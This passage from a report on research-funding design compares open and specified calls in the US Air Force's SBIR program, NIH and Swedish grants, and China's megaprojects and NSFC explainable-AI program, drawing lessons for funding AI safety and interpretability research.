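Evaluators in both kinds of competition independently scored proposals on their technology, team and commercial potential. Officials funded the proposals with the highest total scores until the money ran out. The first award paid for a feasibility study, and was about $50,000 for three months in the open competitions and $150,000 for nine months in the specified ones. Winners could then apply for between $300,000 and $2 million to build a prototype.

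Howell and colleagues used a regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above a cutoff with applicants just below it. Comparing all winners with all losers would be misleading, because better companies are more likely to win and would probably have done better anyway. If the money runs out at a score of 80, a company with 81 gets an award and a company with 79 does not, although the evaluators considered them almost equally good. If companies just above the cutoff go on to win many more military contracts than companies just below it, the award is the likely reason.

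The method fails if someone can move a favored company above the cutoff. That would leave a suspicious cluster of companies just above it, and Howell and colleagues found none. Companies on either side of the cutoff also looked alike on 11 characteristics recorded before the decision, such as earlier patents and military contracts.

The main sample was 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award before. Howell and colleagues followed them until January 2023, at least three years after the last awards. The table shows the share of all these companies that reached each outcome, and how many percentage points an award added or took away.

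| Later outcome | All applicants | Open award | Specified award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside SBIR | 16.6% | +11.4 | −8.6 |
| Venture capital | 9.2% | +11.8 | −0.6 |
| Patent | 11.2% | +8.9 | −8.7 |
| Highly original patent | 3.6% | +7.0 | −1.4 |
| More than one further SBIR award | 3.1% | −0.7 | +9.3 |

Open awards did better on the first four outcomes, though they were a third of the size. Specified awards had no positive effect on any of the four, and the negative figures in their column are too uncertain to show harm. But the rise in further SBIR awards also appears in data going back to 2003. The Defense Department doesn't want companies to keep winning SBIR awards, because the military can use a technology from the program only by buying it under a separate contract. A company that relies on a series of small research awards may never produce anything the military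 uses.

The direction of these results is more certain than their size. For military contracts, the gap between open and specified awards was 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 39. With all 21,365 proposals since 2003 included, the gap was about 9 points, estimated more precisely. The open results also come from only six competitions, compared with 328 specified ones.

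### Different topics or different companies

The open competitions attracted different companies. Nearly 10% of their applicants already had venture capital, compared with about 2% in the specified competitions, and more of them were in San Francisco, Boston or New York. The cutoff comparison shows what an award did for the companies that applied, but an award might do more for a startup than for a traditional defense contractor. If so, the Air Force could have kept its specified topics and advertised them in Silicon Valley.

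Howell and colleagues found that adjusting for each company's age, size and field of technology barely changed the results. They also looked at 507 companies that had applied to specified competitions before entering an open one. An open award raised these companies' chance of a later military contract by 16 percentage points, while specified awards had almost no effect for the same group.

Howell and colleagues also compared the specified topics with each other. A tightly worded topic should attract similar proposals, so they used a computer program to measure how varied each topic's proposals were. An award raised a company's chance of getting a patent by about 7 percentage points more in the third of topics with the most varied proposals than in the other topics. This evidence is weaker than the cutoff comparison because topics were not worded loosely at random, but it supports the same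 conclusion.

In an earlier version of the study, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2021) also examined two other reforms that attracted startups through measures such as faster contracts but still specified the topics. The open competitions had larger effects than either reform.

Attracting startups probably explains much of the advantage of open awards in raising venture capital, while the results for contracts and patents depend more on letting companies choose the topic. The venture capital advantage was 22 points among younger companies and close to zero among older ones, and looser wording in the specified topics made no clear difference to venture capital.

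The likely explanation is that companies knew about technologies the Air Force had never thought to ask for. Anduril, a maker of military hardware and software founded in 2017, won its first government contract through an open competition in 2019 and at least $756 million in further contracts by 2023. But it already had venture capital and might have succeeded without a $50,000 award.

A funder can set a broad topic instead of one as narrow as silver paint or none at all. The Department of Energy's SBIR topics are typically broad, such as solar hardware and software, and an earlier study by Howell found that its awards had strong positive effects. Howell and colleagues think broader topics may be one reason, along with the department's greater success in attracting new companies.

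### Research that nobody will buy

All the measures that favor open awards are signs that somebody might buy the technology. Venture capitalists invest in companies they expect to sell something, companies usually patent what they hope to sell, and a military contract is itself a sale. The evaluators also scored commercial potential, so a proposal with no market started at a disadvantage. These measures match what Congress and the Defense Department wanted from the program, but they can't show whether open competitions are good at producing research that has no customers, which includes much neglected safety work. If a team discovered how to detect deception inside an AI model and published the method for anyone to use, it might end up with no patent, no investors and no contract, and its award would count as a failure in the study.

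Open awards may even work best where there are plenty of other customers. In the larger sample, their advantage in winning military contracts was about 9 points overall but 16 points among companies outside aerospace and defense. Many of these companies were adapting a product they already planned to sell to civilians. The awards did bring in private investment that would not otherwise have come, but work that needs only a $50,000 award to attract investors is very different from work that investors will never fund.

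The same problem affects the estimates of value for money. The 2023 revision of the earlier paper estimated that one more open competition would give the Air Force about $700,000 more in net benefit than one more specified competition. The Cato Institute summary uses an older estimate of roughly $1 million, and warns that switching entirely to open topics might be a mistake because specified ones may have benefits that the data don't capture. Policymakers were persuaded to expand open topics. The Air Force planned to put 80% of the budget for these competitions into them, and in 2022 Congress required every part of the Defense Department with an SBIR program to offer at least one open topic a year.

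Like the Air Force, a safety funder wouldn't know what outsiders could offer, which is a good reason to hold some open competitions. But applicants to an open call propose what they already want to do. If researchers avoid a subject because it is difficult, unfashionable or bad for their careers, an open call won't lead them to work on it.

### The price of changing direction

The NIH uses specified calls partly to address this problem. Most of its applicants choose their own subjects, but it also issues requests for applications, which reserve money for a particular subject. NIH staff told the economist Kyle Myers that they use these calls to fill gaps where the agency has no active grants. Myers also quotes Thomas Insel, then head of the National Institute of Mental Health, who wanted the calls to open up relatively neglected fields and support risky work that might do badly in ordinary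 peer review. Each call has its own review panel, so the NIH changes who judges the proposals as well as their subject.

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to draw scientists to a new subject. About 140,000 scientists could have applied to the funding calls in the study. A computer program compared each scientist's earlier papers with the text of each call, giving extra weight to rare terms that appeared in both. Across the more than 20 million pairs of scientist and call, the average chance that the scientist applied was about 1 in 1,800. Myers then estimated how that chance changed with the money on offer and with the call's similarity to the scientist's past work, allowing for the competition the scientist would expect. Comparing the two effects shows how much extra money makes up for a given change of direction.

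The NIH would have to offer about four times as much funding to move a scientist by one standard deviation of similarity. An abstract of the 2018 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts this at an extra $1 million a year and calls the change "qualitatively small". Myers illustrates it with a virologist who has tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A very similar next project would be to test a dengue vaccine in the same species. A project one standard deviation further away, though it would look like the same job to most outsiders, would be to test a DNA vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV, again in rhesus monkeys.

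In practice the NIH paid far less than four times as much. First-year awards under specified calls were about 9% larger than open awards in the same research area, and about 22% larger when Myers compared awards to the same scientist. These modest premiums were enough because most applicants already worked on similar topics. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call's topic had roughly 100 times as much effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile.

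Myers also found that specified calls attracted scientists who were more productive, which may more than make up for the calls' extra cost. This helps an agency that wants more papers on a given subject. The gain for research as a whole is smaller, because these scientists would have been productive on something else.

The fourfold figure may be too high for interpretability. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, while an AI researcher who changes subject can usually keep the same computers. But learning a new field and building a reputation in it still take time. Part of the price may also compensate scientists for doing unattractive work, since NIH staff aim these calls at subjects that scientists have tended to neglect. A safety funder would have to pay that part too. It might get more for its money by supporting doctoral students, who have less to give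 up because they have not yet specialized.

### Winners who move no further than losers

Even scientists who accept the money may not change direction much. *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) examined 21 specified calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research issued between 2011 and 2018. It measured how closely scientists' publications matched the text of each call, and compared winners, unsuccessful applicants and similar scientists who had not applied.

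Applicants shifted their research toward the call's topic more than non-applicants did, but successful applicants shifted no more than unsuccessful ones. Differences in how much they published afterwards did not explain this. The lack of an additional shift among successful applicants was most striking for men and junior researchers.

Mancuso and Broström suggest that applying for a grant can by itself change a scientist's research. People who write a proposal read about the subject, find collaborators and have ideas they may pursue with other money. But the applicants may already have been turning to the subject before the call appeared. Matching them with similar scientists reduces this problem but can't remove it, because nobody can observe what a scientist was planning. Either way, the grants themselves seem to have redirected very little research.

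If announcing a subject is enough to attract some researchers, a funder can do that cheaply. The NIH now publishes "highlighted topics" to tell scientists what it is interested in, but these are not funding calls. One example, *Advancing “Science of Science” Research to Understand and Strengthen the Biomedical Research* (2026), directs interested researchers to the agency's ordinary open competitions. A funder that announces the wrong subject this way loses almost nothing. But the announcement is unlikely to attract anyone who would need a large payment to switch subjects.

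Any shift may also be temporary. Myers found that winners of NIH calls on specified subjects at first published work close to the subject but drifted away from it within a few years, as Mancuso and Broström note. *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein, 2019) quotes a draft in which Myers says lasting change would probably need much larger and sustained investment. A study of calls in France, summarized by Mancuso and Broström, found that other researchers cited work from open calls more often, while scientists with themed grants gained a wider range of co-authors.

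### Choosing a call for interpretability research

Suppose a public funder has $10 million for interpretability research and usually pays $500,000 per project. It especially wants methods that use a model's internal workings to predict which new tasks the model will fail at. The figures are invented, except for the price of getting a team to switch subjects, which follows Myers's fourfold estimate.

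With an open call for any interpretability research, the funder can pay for 20 projects. If a tenth of the good proposals are about predicting failures, it gets two projects on the problem it cares about.

Suppose a funder with $10 million issues a call limited to research on predicting failures. Six good teams already work close enough to the subject to apply for the usual $500,000, but any other team would want $2 million to switch. If the funder offers grants of $2 million, the six nearby teams will ask for that much too, and the money will run out after five projects. The funder would do better to offer the usual amount, fund the six nearby teams for $3 million and spend the other $7 million on an open call.

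| Plan | Projects on predicting failures | Other interpretability projects |
|---|---|---|
| Open call only | 2 | 18 |
| Specified call, $2 million each | 5 | 0 |
| Specified call at $500,000, then open call | about 7 | about 13 |

The combined plan is better only if the funder has a reasonable chance, *p*, of having picked the right problem. Suppose an ordinary project is worth 1, and a project on predicting failures is worth 5 if the funder is right and 0 if it is wrong. The six specified grants are then worth 6 × 5*p*, or 30*p*. An open grant has a 90% chance of going to an ordinary project and a 10% chance of going to one on predicting failures, so it is worth 0.9 + 0.5*p* on average, and six are worth 5.4 + 3*p*. The specified grants are worth more if *p* is above 20%, which is a fairly low threshold.

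Paying a team to switch is much harder to justify. One $2 million grant is worth 5*p*, while the same money buys four open grants worth 3.6 + 2*p*, so the open grants are better even if the funder is certain it is right. Paying for the switch would be better if it only doubled the price and the funder were more than 45% sure, or if the price stayed at four times the usual amount but success were worth 20 instead of 5 and the funder were more than 30% sure. Large payments to redirect researchers therefore make sense only for problems far more important than the alternatives, or where switching is much cheaper than in medicine.

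The funder can improve its odds by specifying the result it wants and leaving the method open. A call for any technique that predicts failures better than ordinary testing would let teams propose ideas the funder had not considered, which seems to be why the Air Force's open competitions worked. A call for one named technique would repeat Japan's mistake on a smaller scale. When Congress asked for research on the Zika virus in 2016, the NIH issued a broader call that covered a long list of dangerous pathogens, with a Zika vaccine as one item.

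The funder would also need to change how it scores proposals in both calls. The Air Force's evaluators gave points for commercial potential, and a safety funder that used the same criteria would give lower scores to the projects that most needed public money. It could instead score the expected benefit to people outside the applicant's organization, though reviewers would find that harder to judge than sales.

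## China's science megaprojects

China's 2006 science plan contained sixteen large programs like Japan's Fifth Generation project, on subjects the government had chosen. For each of these megaprojects, the central government sets a goal and a budget and puts particular bodies in charge. Some aim to catch up with foreign companies in a profitable industry, while others mainly benefit the public, for example by making water cleaner.

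### From the 2006 plan to the 2026 plan

In January 2006, China began a 15-year plan that called for an "innovation-oriented society" by 2020 and world leadership in science and technology by 2050 (Cao, Suttmeier and Simon, *China's 15-year science and technology plan*, 2006). The plan's slogan was "indigenous innovation", which meant relying less on foreign technology.

The government named thirteen of the sixteen megaprojects and kept three military ones secret. Most of the projects listed in *China's Medium- and Long-Term Plan* (National Research Council, 2012) involve technologies China wanted to build for itself, including computer chips, nuclear reactors, wireless networks and large aircraft. The list also includes drug development, genetically modified crops and water pollution control. Four separate programs covered more basic science, including protein and quantum research.

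Progress was slow at first. Wu Hequan, a member of China's national political advisory body, complained in a speech that starting the program had taken a fifth of the plan's 15 years and that many projects had not yet done any substantial research. Shine's *Key science projects criticized for 'retarded progress'*, which reported the speech, put planned spending at 500 billion yuan, then about $73 billion. According to Naughton's *The Turning Point* (2021), the money came faster after the global financial crisis began at the end of 2008. The timing of the spending therefore seems to have depended on the economy as well as on the research.

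The State Council, China's cabinet, announced a second group of megaprojects in its *National 13th Five-Year Plan for S&T Innovation* (2016). These run until 2030, and one is on AI. The current five-year plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026, calls for "extraordinary measures" to make China less dependent on foreign technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The plan contains 109 major projects, a broader category than research megaprojects. SESEC's *China Charts 15th Five-Year Plan, Prioritizing Tech, Green Growth, and Opening Up* counts 28 that deal with new industries, frontier technology and research facilities. The science minister, Yin Hejun, also promised new national research projects, and CGTN (2026) reported that integrated circuits came first on the list.

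### Who proposes and who decides

China's Ministry of Science and Technology and two other central bodies issued detailed rules for civilian megaprojects in *国家科技重大专项（民口）管理规定* (2017). The rules define a megaproject as an effort meant to deliver a major strategic product, a key technology that many users need, or a large engineering project within a fixed time. They describe the choice of subject as mainly top-down, with some input from below.

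1. The science ministry, the finance ministry and the state planning commission bring together experts in technology, economics, management and finance. This committee drafts a plan with final and intermediate goals, a technical approach and a budget.

2. An advisory committee comments on the draft. It then goes to a conference of ministries, to a leading group on science reform and finally to the State Council, which decides. The most important cases go to the Communist Party's Central Committee.

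3. A lead organization runs the megaproject with advice from a group of experts under a chief engineer. Each year it issues a guide to the research it wants.

4. A separate management agency takes applications and organizes expert reviews. The lead organization approves the winners after the three central bodies have checked them. It can also give work directly to a chosen institution.

5. At the end, the three central bodies judge whether the megaproject met its targets, how well its managers ran it and spent the money, and what effect it had.

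The second step is a hierarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense. If the conference, the leading group and the State Council each had a 40% chance of approving a good but unfamiliar idea, and judged independently, the idea would pass all three 6.4% of the time. They probably don't judge independently, because officials have reason to find out what their superiors want. A subject the leadership likes can therefore pass easily, but one it dislikes has no other way to become a megaproject.

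Changing a megaproject is slow for the same reason. The central bodies evaluate each one in stages and can recommend a new technical approach, which is an improvement on Japan's project. But major changes to the overall goals, budget or schedule need the State Council's approval, whereas a DARPA program manager can change a team's milestones after a quarterly report.

The rules also require institutions that develop patentable technology in a megaproject to license it to other organizations in China, either free or for a fee. This spreads knowledge more widely than a company would choose to, but foreign researchers have no right to a license, and some projects are secret.

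### Matching funds

The funding rules, *国家科技重大专项（民口）资金管理办法*, reserve the central government's money mainly for basic and public-interest research that markets do not fund effectively, and for technology that competing companies all need. This is the kind of research that Nelson and Arrow thought markets would neglect. The rules also allow some support for getting products ready for market.

The requirement for matching funds works against this aim. *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, found that applicants generally need money from local government and that outside funds often have to equal or exceed the central grant.

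Suppose a project costs 100 million yuan and the central government pays half. A manufacturer that expects to earn 60 million from the result will pay the other 50 million. A research institute with a new way to clean lakes might create 500 million yuan of public benefit but earn only 5 million, so it can't afford to take part unless a local government pays. A city has less reason to pay if most of the benefit goes to people downstream in another province. Interpretability research would be even harder to fund, since its benefits are not tied to any one place.

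An earlier version of the funding rules, *民口科技重大专项资金管理暂行办法*, generally provided money in advance for basic and public-interest research, but paid afterwards for projects with a product that officials could check. This is sensible because a team studying a difficult question may have no results for years. The rules also usually paid afterwards when several institutions worked separately toward the same goal. That gives the government more than one attempt at a problem, as Arrow recommended, but only institutions that can cover their own costs in the meantime can compete.

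### An airliner and clean water

The large aircraft project was an effort to catch up, since Boeing and Airbus already sold the kind of plane China wanted to make. Its best-known result is the C919, China's first domestically produced large airliner. The plane first flew in 2017 and began carrying airline passengers in 2023, and both milestones were easy to confirm without expert review.

The C919 was a real milestone, but it fell well short of the government's larger aim of technological independence. It entered service with Western engines. Twenty years after the megaproject began, the Congressional Research Service still lists aircraft among the technologies for which China depends on the United States, Europe and Japan, and the 2026 plan makes engines for large aircraft a priority.

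Boeing and Airbus were already spending heavily on airliners, so this research was not neglected globally. China may still gain from having its own supplier, but a government that wanted to correct market failures would not have started with airliners.

The water pollution project fits that purpose much better, since a cleaner river is a public good. But it is harder to tell how much the research helped than it is with an aircraft project, where a passenger flight is evidence enough. China's rivers became considerably cleaner in the 2010s, but the government also built sewage plants and closed polluting factories during that period. Measuring the research's contribution would require comparing similar rivers where its methods were and were not used.

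The cost of either success is also unclear. Colvin and colleagues found project guides for only four megaprojects, including the water project. Most megaprojects published neither their guides nor their awards, so it is impossible to tell from these documents whether the water project did more good per yuan than the airliner.

The official Science and Technology Daily credits the megaprojects with attracting the country's best researchers. That may well be true, but subjects without a megaproject may have lost some of their best people as a result.

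### Shi and Rao's criticism

The most prominent criticism of the system came from Yigong Shi, a dean at Tsinghua University, and Yi Rao, a dean at Peking University, both biologists who had returned from the United States. In *China's Research Culture*, an editorial in Science, Shi and Rao (2010) argued that connections decided who received megaproject grants, which ranged from tens to hundreds of millions of yuan.

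Shi and Rao mainly criticized the annual guides, not the reviews of individual proposals. Officials appointed the committees that wrote the guides, and the chairs usually cooperated with the officials. The guides were supposed to describe national needs, but were often so narrow that everyone could tell which scientist would get the money. "Expert opinions" simply reflected an understanding between a few bureaucrats and their favorite scientists. Shi and Rao wrote that for major grants, doing good research was "not as important as schmoozing with powerful bureaucrats".

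Narrow topics are more harmful in Shi and Rao's account than in the Air Force's competitions because the people who expect to win can influence how the topics are worded. A scientist who works on a neglected subject but lacks connections is therefore ruled out before anyone reads the proposals.

Reliance on a small number of funders also made the system hard to correct, because the people best placed to tell the government it had chosen badly depended on the same officials for money. Shi and Rao reported that some scientists who disliked the system stayed silent for fear of losing future grants. Others, including people recently back from abroad, learned to use it.

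The editorial contains no data, so it can't show how common favoritism was. A science ministry spokesman said Shi and Rao had their facts wrong, according to Times Higher Education's *From where I sit* (2010), although many Chinese scholars seem to have agreed with them. Their account is credible as testimony because both were insiders with more to lose than to gain by publishing it.

### Reforms since 2010

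The government responded to some of these problems. In 2014 it announced that it would merge hundreds of overlapping and underperforming research programs into five funding channels, one of which was the megaprojects. The 2017 rules had separate management agencies handle applications. Reviewers now had to come from a national pool and stay out of cases in which they had an interest, and the agency normally had to publish their names. Scientists had at least 50 days to apply to an open competition. In principle, members of a megaproject's expert group could not take grants from that megaproject.

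Most of these reforms make proposal reviews fairer but do much less about Shi and Rao's complaint that the guides themselves favored certain people. The lead organization still writes the guide with help from its expert group and the management agency, and the three central bodies check only whether the guide follows the rules. An expert can no longer write a topic for their own laboratory but could still write one for a former student's. The lead organization can also avoid open competition by giving work directly to an institution.

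Some scientists remain unhappy for other reasons. In *The Bureaucratisation of Chinese Research*, Zhang, a biologist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's largest research organization, accepts that Chinese science is flourishing in quantity. But Zhang objects to "resource-driven research", in which large centrally managed programs and bureaucratic assessments shape what scientists do. Fairer reviews would not solve that problem, because scientists would still choose their work based on where the funding is.

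### Do Chinese subsidies raise innovation?

Economists have not been able to measure the return on most megaprojects, but they have studied Chinese support for companies in general. In *Picking Winners?*, Branstetter, Li and Ren (2022) examined the direct subsidies that companies on China's stock exchanges reported between 2007 and 2018, which rose from $4 billion to $29 billion a year. Research assistants and a language model sorted about 500,000 subsidies by purpose, though many companies gave no clear purpose.

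Branstetter and colleagues then estimated each company's productivity, meaning its sales for a given amount of labor, capital and materials. When a company's productivity was 10% higher, its subsidies the next year were about 0.4% lower. When its subsidies doubled, its productivity was about 0.8% lower in the same year. Both differences are tiny, but neither suggests that the government was favoring more productive companies.

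Subsidies for research and innovation had no statistically significant effect on productivity, and companies that received them did not spend noticeably more on research. They may have used public money to replace their own. Another possible explanation, from interviews with managers and consultants, is that companies increasingly hired brokers to find and apply for subsidies on commission, and did not necessarily change their plans to suit the government's aims.

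This evidence is descriptive and doesn't show that subsidies cause poor performance. A local government might give a company more money because it is already in trouble. Subsidies also include far more than megaproject grants.

Branstetter and colleagues review several studies of Innofund, a national program for small technology companies. Two studies compared recipients with similar companies and found benefits, including more patents and higher productivity. A third used the program's internal records and the same cutoff method as the Air Force study, and found no improvement in survival, patenting or venture capital. The third study doesn't settle whether the program helps companies, but its result deserves more weight because companies that look similar may still differ in their managers or connections.

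Two other studies help explain how subsidies can increase reported research without raising productivity much. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied a program that cut taxes for companies whose research spending passed a threshold. It estimated that 24.2% of the reported research was other spending relabeled as research, and that doubling real research would raise productivity by 9%. *Picking 'winners' in China* (Anthony Howell, 2017) found that subsidies promoted innovation in higher-technology industries but reduced the economic performance of the companies that got them.

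The most favorable study is also about research spending as a whole. In *Innovation versus imitation*, König, Song and colleagues (2022) fitted a model of economic growth to data on Chinese manufacturers from 2007 to 2012. They concluded that research was already an important source of productivity growth, even though state support often went to the wrong companies. A moderate, general increase in subsidies would have raised growth, but very generous subsidies would have lowered it because companies would have put too little effort into copying good technology.

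These results are evidence against subsidizing companies to make them more productive, but much weaker evidence about public goods. If a company discovered a cheap way to remove a poison from rivers and everyone used it, the company's own productivity might not change. Branstetter and colleagues report that one study of wider benefits found that subsidies greatly increased China's shipbuilding output but produced few gains for other Chinese industries. Ships are private goods, so this is only indirect evidence about research on water or disease.

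### Basic research and the NSFC

Basic research received about 5% of China's total research spending for most of the 2006 plan, and passed 6% only in 2019. The official figure for 2024 was about 6.9%, compared with roughly 15% in the United States. Companies generally have little incentive to do basic research, but their share of research spending can't explain the gap because it is similar in both countries. In China it is more than 77%, according to China Daily (2026).

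The main alternative to the megaprojects is the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), which funds basic research through a large number of mostly small grants. It has budgeted 41.86 billion yuan (about $6.15 billion) for its research programs in 2026, 6.09% more than it spent in 2025 (CGTN, 2026). Even Shi and Rao thought scientific merit might still decide the NSFC's smaller grants.

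Over 40 years the NSFC has supported about 880,000 projects with 460.8 billion yuan, an average of roughly 520,000 yuan each. One megaproject grant of 100 million yuan would pay for about 190 such grants. The small grants couldn't fund a spacecraft, but they let many more researchers pursue ideas that no ministry has asked for.

### Why the announced sums mislead

Foreign governments often learn about Chinese research from announcements of very large sums. Colvin and colleagues describe one from the city of Tianjin, which said it would set up a $15 billion fund for the AI industry. People compared this with US federal spending on AI research, although Tianjin had not spent the $15 billion, and the sum was not a yearly amount, did not come from the central government and was not only for research.

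Many such funds are "guiding funds", in which a government puts in part of the money and seeks the rest from other investors. They buy shares in companies, which can spend the money on advertising or offices as well as research. Suppose a city announces a fund of 10 billion yuan over ten years, raises half of it, and the companies spend a fifth of that on research. That pays for 100 million yuan of research a year, a hundredth of the announced total.

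For a fairer comparison, the IDA team looked for central government spending on AI research in 2018, using the definition of AI in the official US budget figures.

| Funding channel | Amount examined ($ million) | AI research ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| NSFC | 3,250 | 32 |
| National Key R&D Programs | 3,325 | 24 |
| AI megaproject | 131 | 82 |

The total was $138 million. Project labels were a poor guide to content. A search for AI-related words found 61 projects in the National Key R&D Programs, which fund targeted applied research, but only 11 were mainly about AI. The megaproject figure is even rougher because the government had published a single budget for 16 research tasks. The team assumed that each task got an equal share and counted the ten that fitted the US definition.

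The $138 million is a lower bound, so it doesn't show that China spends little on AI research. It leaves out military work, research institutes' regular budgets and AI research inside projects on other subjects. The NSFC and the National Key R&D Programs together made up only about 10% of the $60 billion that Chinese governments spent on civilian research that year. Even the NSFC's well-documented grants are hard to compare with American ones, because US grants can pay senior researchers' salaries and NSFC grants can't. Colvin and colleagues decided that no credible national total was possible.

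Outsiders should be at least as careful with any Chinese announcement about AI safety. A large sum announced for "safe and controllable AI" could pay for factory robots, censorship tools or ordinary product testing, and the money might never reach researchers.

### Goals that officials can see

China's process for approving and evaluating megaprojects favors work with visible results. Officials need a goal they can describe to the State Council years in advance, and at the end evaluators first check whether the project met its targets. An airliner and a Moon landing suit this process well. The water project shows that the government can also choose a public good, but officials can measure pollution, and millions of people already see it.

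This could bias an official's choice of projects. Suppose an official can back either of two projects, each with a 50% chance of success. One would produce a machine worth 10 to the country, and everyone would notice if it worked. The other would prevent accidents and be worth 30, but evaluators would recognize a success only one time in five. The second project has three times the expected benefit, 15 compared with 5. But if officials get credit in proportion to the success that evaluators can see, the machine earns an expected credit of 5 and the accident research only 3, so the official will choose the machine.

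The accident research would win if evaluators could recognize more than a third of its successes. Better ways of measuring safety would therefore help researchers and also give officials a reason to fund the work. But a poor measure could make matters worse. If a megaproject promised that AI models would pass a certain safety test by 2030, its teams would have a strong incentive to train models to pass that test, whether or not the models became safer.

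Evaluating teams against targets would also discourage negative results. A team that showed a popular interpretability method to be unreliable might appear to have failed. Yet its finding might keep companies from trusting the method, which could be more useful than a modest improvement to it.

Megaprojects could be more useful for building equipment that safety researchers share. A government could build them a large computing center, or a collection of AI models with deliberately hidden faults that anyone could use to test a new method. Officials can check whether these exist and work, and they don't need to predict which researcher will use them best.

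## China's funding of explainable AI and AI safety

Research on how AI models work is poorly suited to a megaproject, because officials would struggle to check whether it had succeeded. The smaller grants of the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) suit it better. Since 2022, the NSFC has invited proposals for a Major Research Program on Explainable and Generalizable Next-Generation AI Methods. The program's title and stated goals have barely changed, but its topics have. By 2026, seven of the eleven topics were uses of AI in science, engineering or medicine, and only one was about understanding neural networks.

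### The explainable-AI program

The NSFC's *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南* (2022), a guide for applicants, gives the reasons for the program. Neural networks had made important advances, but they were hard to explain, needed a lot of data and computing power, and rested on weak theory. They also performed poorly on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model go wrong. The NSFC wanted to replace these "black box" algorithms with methods that combine explicit rules with learning from data.

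The program aims to build new models that people can understand from the start, to develop a mathematical theory of deep learning, and to apply new AI methods to science. Although Chinese uses one word, 可解释, for both "explainable" and "interpretable", the program does not focus mainly on interpretability in the sense of looking inside existing models. Every guide also says the program should help China lead the next round of international competition in science and technology.

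Each year the NSFC publishes a list of research directions, and scientists design their own projects within one of them, which gives them more freedom than a megaproject does. Only scientists with a senior professional title can apply, which rules out doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers.

The table shows how many awards the NSFC planned each year and what they would cost in total. The later figures come from the NSFC's *Notice on the Release of the "Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects"* (2023), *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2024年度项目指南* (2024), *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) and *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* (2026).

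| Year | Exploratory grants | Key projects | Integration projects | Total (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20–25 | 6–8 | 0 | 34–44 |
| 2023 | 25–30 | 6–8 | 0 | 38–48 |
| 2024 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 38 |
| 2025 | 15 | 6 | 3 | 48–60 |
| 2026 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 22–30 |

Exploratory grants were worth about 800,000 yuan until 2024 and half that in 2025. Key projects received about 3 million yuan each until 2026, when the NSFC cut them to 2 million (just under $300,000) for three years. Integration projects are the largest, at 8 to 12 million yuan in 2025 and 3 to 5 million in 2026.

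The five calls total 180 to 220 million yuan, or roughly $25 million to $30 million. That is less than half the estimated cost of DARPA's Explainable AI program, although NSFC grants don't cover senior researchers' salaries.

The number of awards has fallen more sharply than the funding, from more than 30 in 2023 to 9 in 2026. The NSFC dropped exploratory grants, which were for novel topics, only from this program. NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026) describes four other major programs that still offered between 12 and 25 each. The reason may be the program's age, since integration projects build on earlier results and a program would naturally fund more of them toward its end. Even so, far fewer teams now get to try an unusual approach to explaining AI.

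### How the topics changed

The directions in the guides fall into three groups. Some are meant to explain why neural networks behave as they do, or to protect models and their data from attack. Others are meant to produce new AI methods and tools, such as network designs or systems for managing data. The rest apply AI to science, engineering or medicine. The next table sorts the directions by main purpose.

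| Year | Understanding or securing models | New AI methods and tools | Applying AI | All directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| 2023 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 18 |
| 2024 | 4 | 11 | 4 | 19 |
| 2025 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 17 |
| 2026 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 11 |

In 2023, two research directions concerned the theory of deep learning, one on how well networks handle new data and the other on what happens during training. By 2025, the questions were closer to the models people use. One direction covered oddities of training such as grokking, in which a model suddenly begins to handle new examples long after memorizing the old ones. The other covered large models, including why step-by-step reasoning helps them. Only one integration project remained in 2026. It will study why models improve predictably as they grow, why training sometimes becomes unstable, and what makes a model memorize instead of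 reason. The team must test its results on models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), though leading models are far larger.

This research is useful, but companies have good reasons to pay for it themselves. The NSFC wants the 2026 team to produce guidelines for training large models, which would save any developer money, and a new design that outperforms the standard one. The team could meet both targets without making it easier to tell whether a particular model is safe.

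The 2025 and 2026 guides have no direction on security, though earlier guides did. The 2022 guide had one direction on safe and reliable AI and another on privacy. In 2023, a single direction combined privacy with defenses against adversarial examples and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The 2024 version added ways to rate the fairness and reliability of large models. One 2026 project, on AI systems that simulate the physical world, does include some work on planning under risk.

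The new methods on the 2023 list included networks modeled on the brain, better human-computer interaction, and a research direction that combined data with stored knowledge specifically to make networks explainable. Brain-inspired AI was still on the list in 2025 but not in 2026. The remaining methods in 2026 were networks with built-in geometric symmetry, a platform on which AI agents prepare data, and the simulation project.

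The applications have become more ambitious and more industrial. In 2023 they mostly involved solving equations, designing drugs and analyzing laboratory images. The 2025 list added virtual cells, rare diseases and new metals. The 2026 list included fusion reactors, semiconductor measurement, a diagnostic model to be tested in at least 100 medical institutions, and aerospace engines, for which the team must build at least three prototypes with different levels of thrust. Arcesati (2026), in *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call*, interprets the 2026 call as part of a long-term strategy to build AI into all of science, despite the modest size of the awards.

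Counting the directions that mention explainable or interpretable methods anywhere in their descriptions is cruder than sorting them by purpose, but it requires less judgment. Five of 18 directions mentioned such methods in 2023, four of 17 in 2025, and one of 11 in 2026. The 2026 direction was about scientific imaging.

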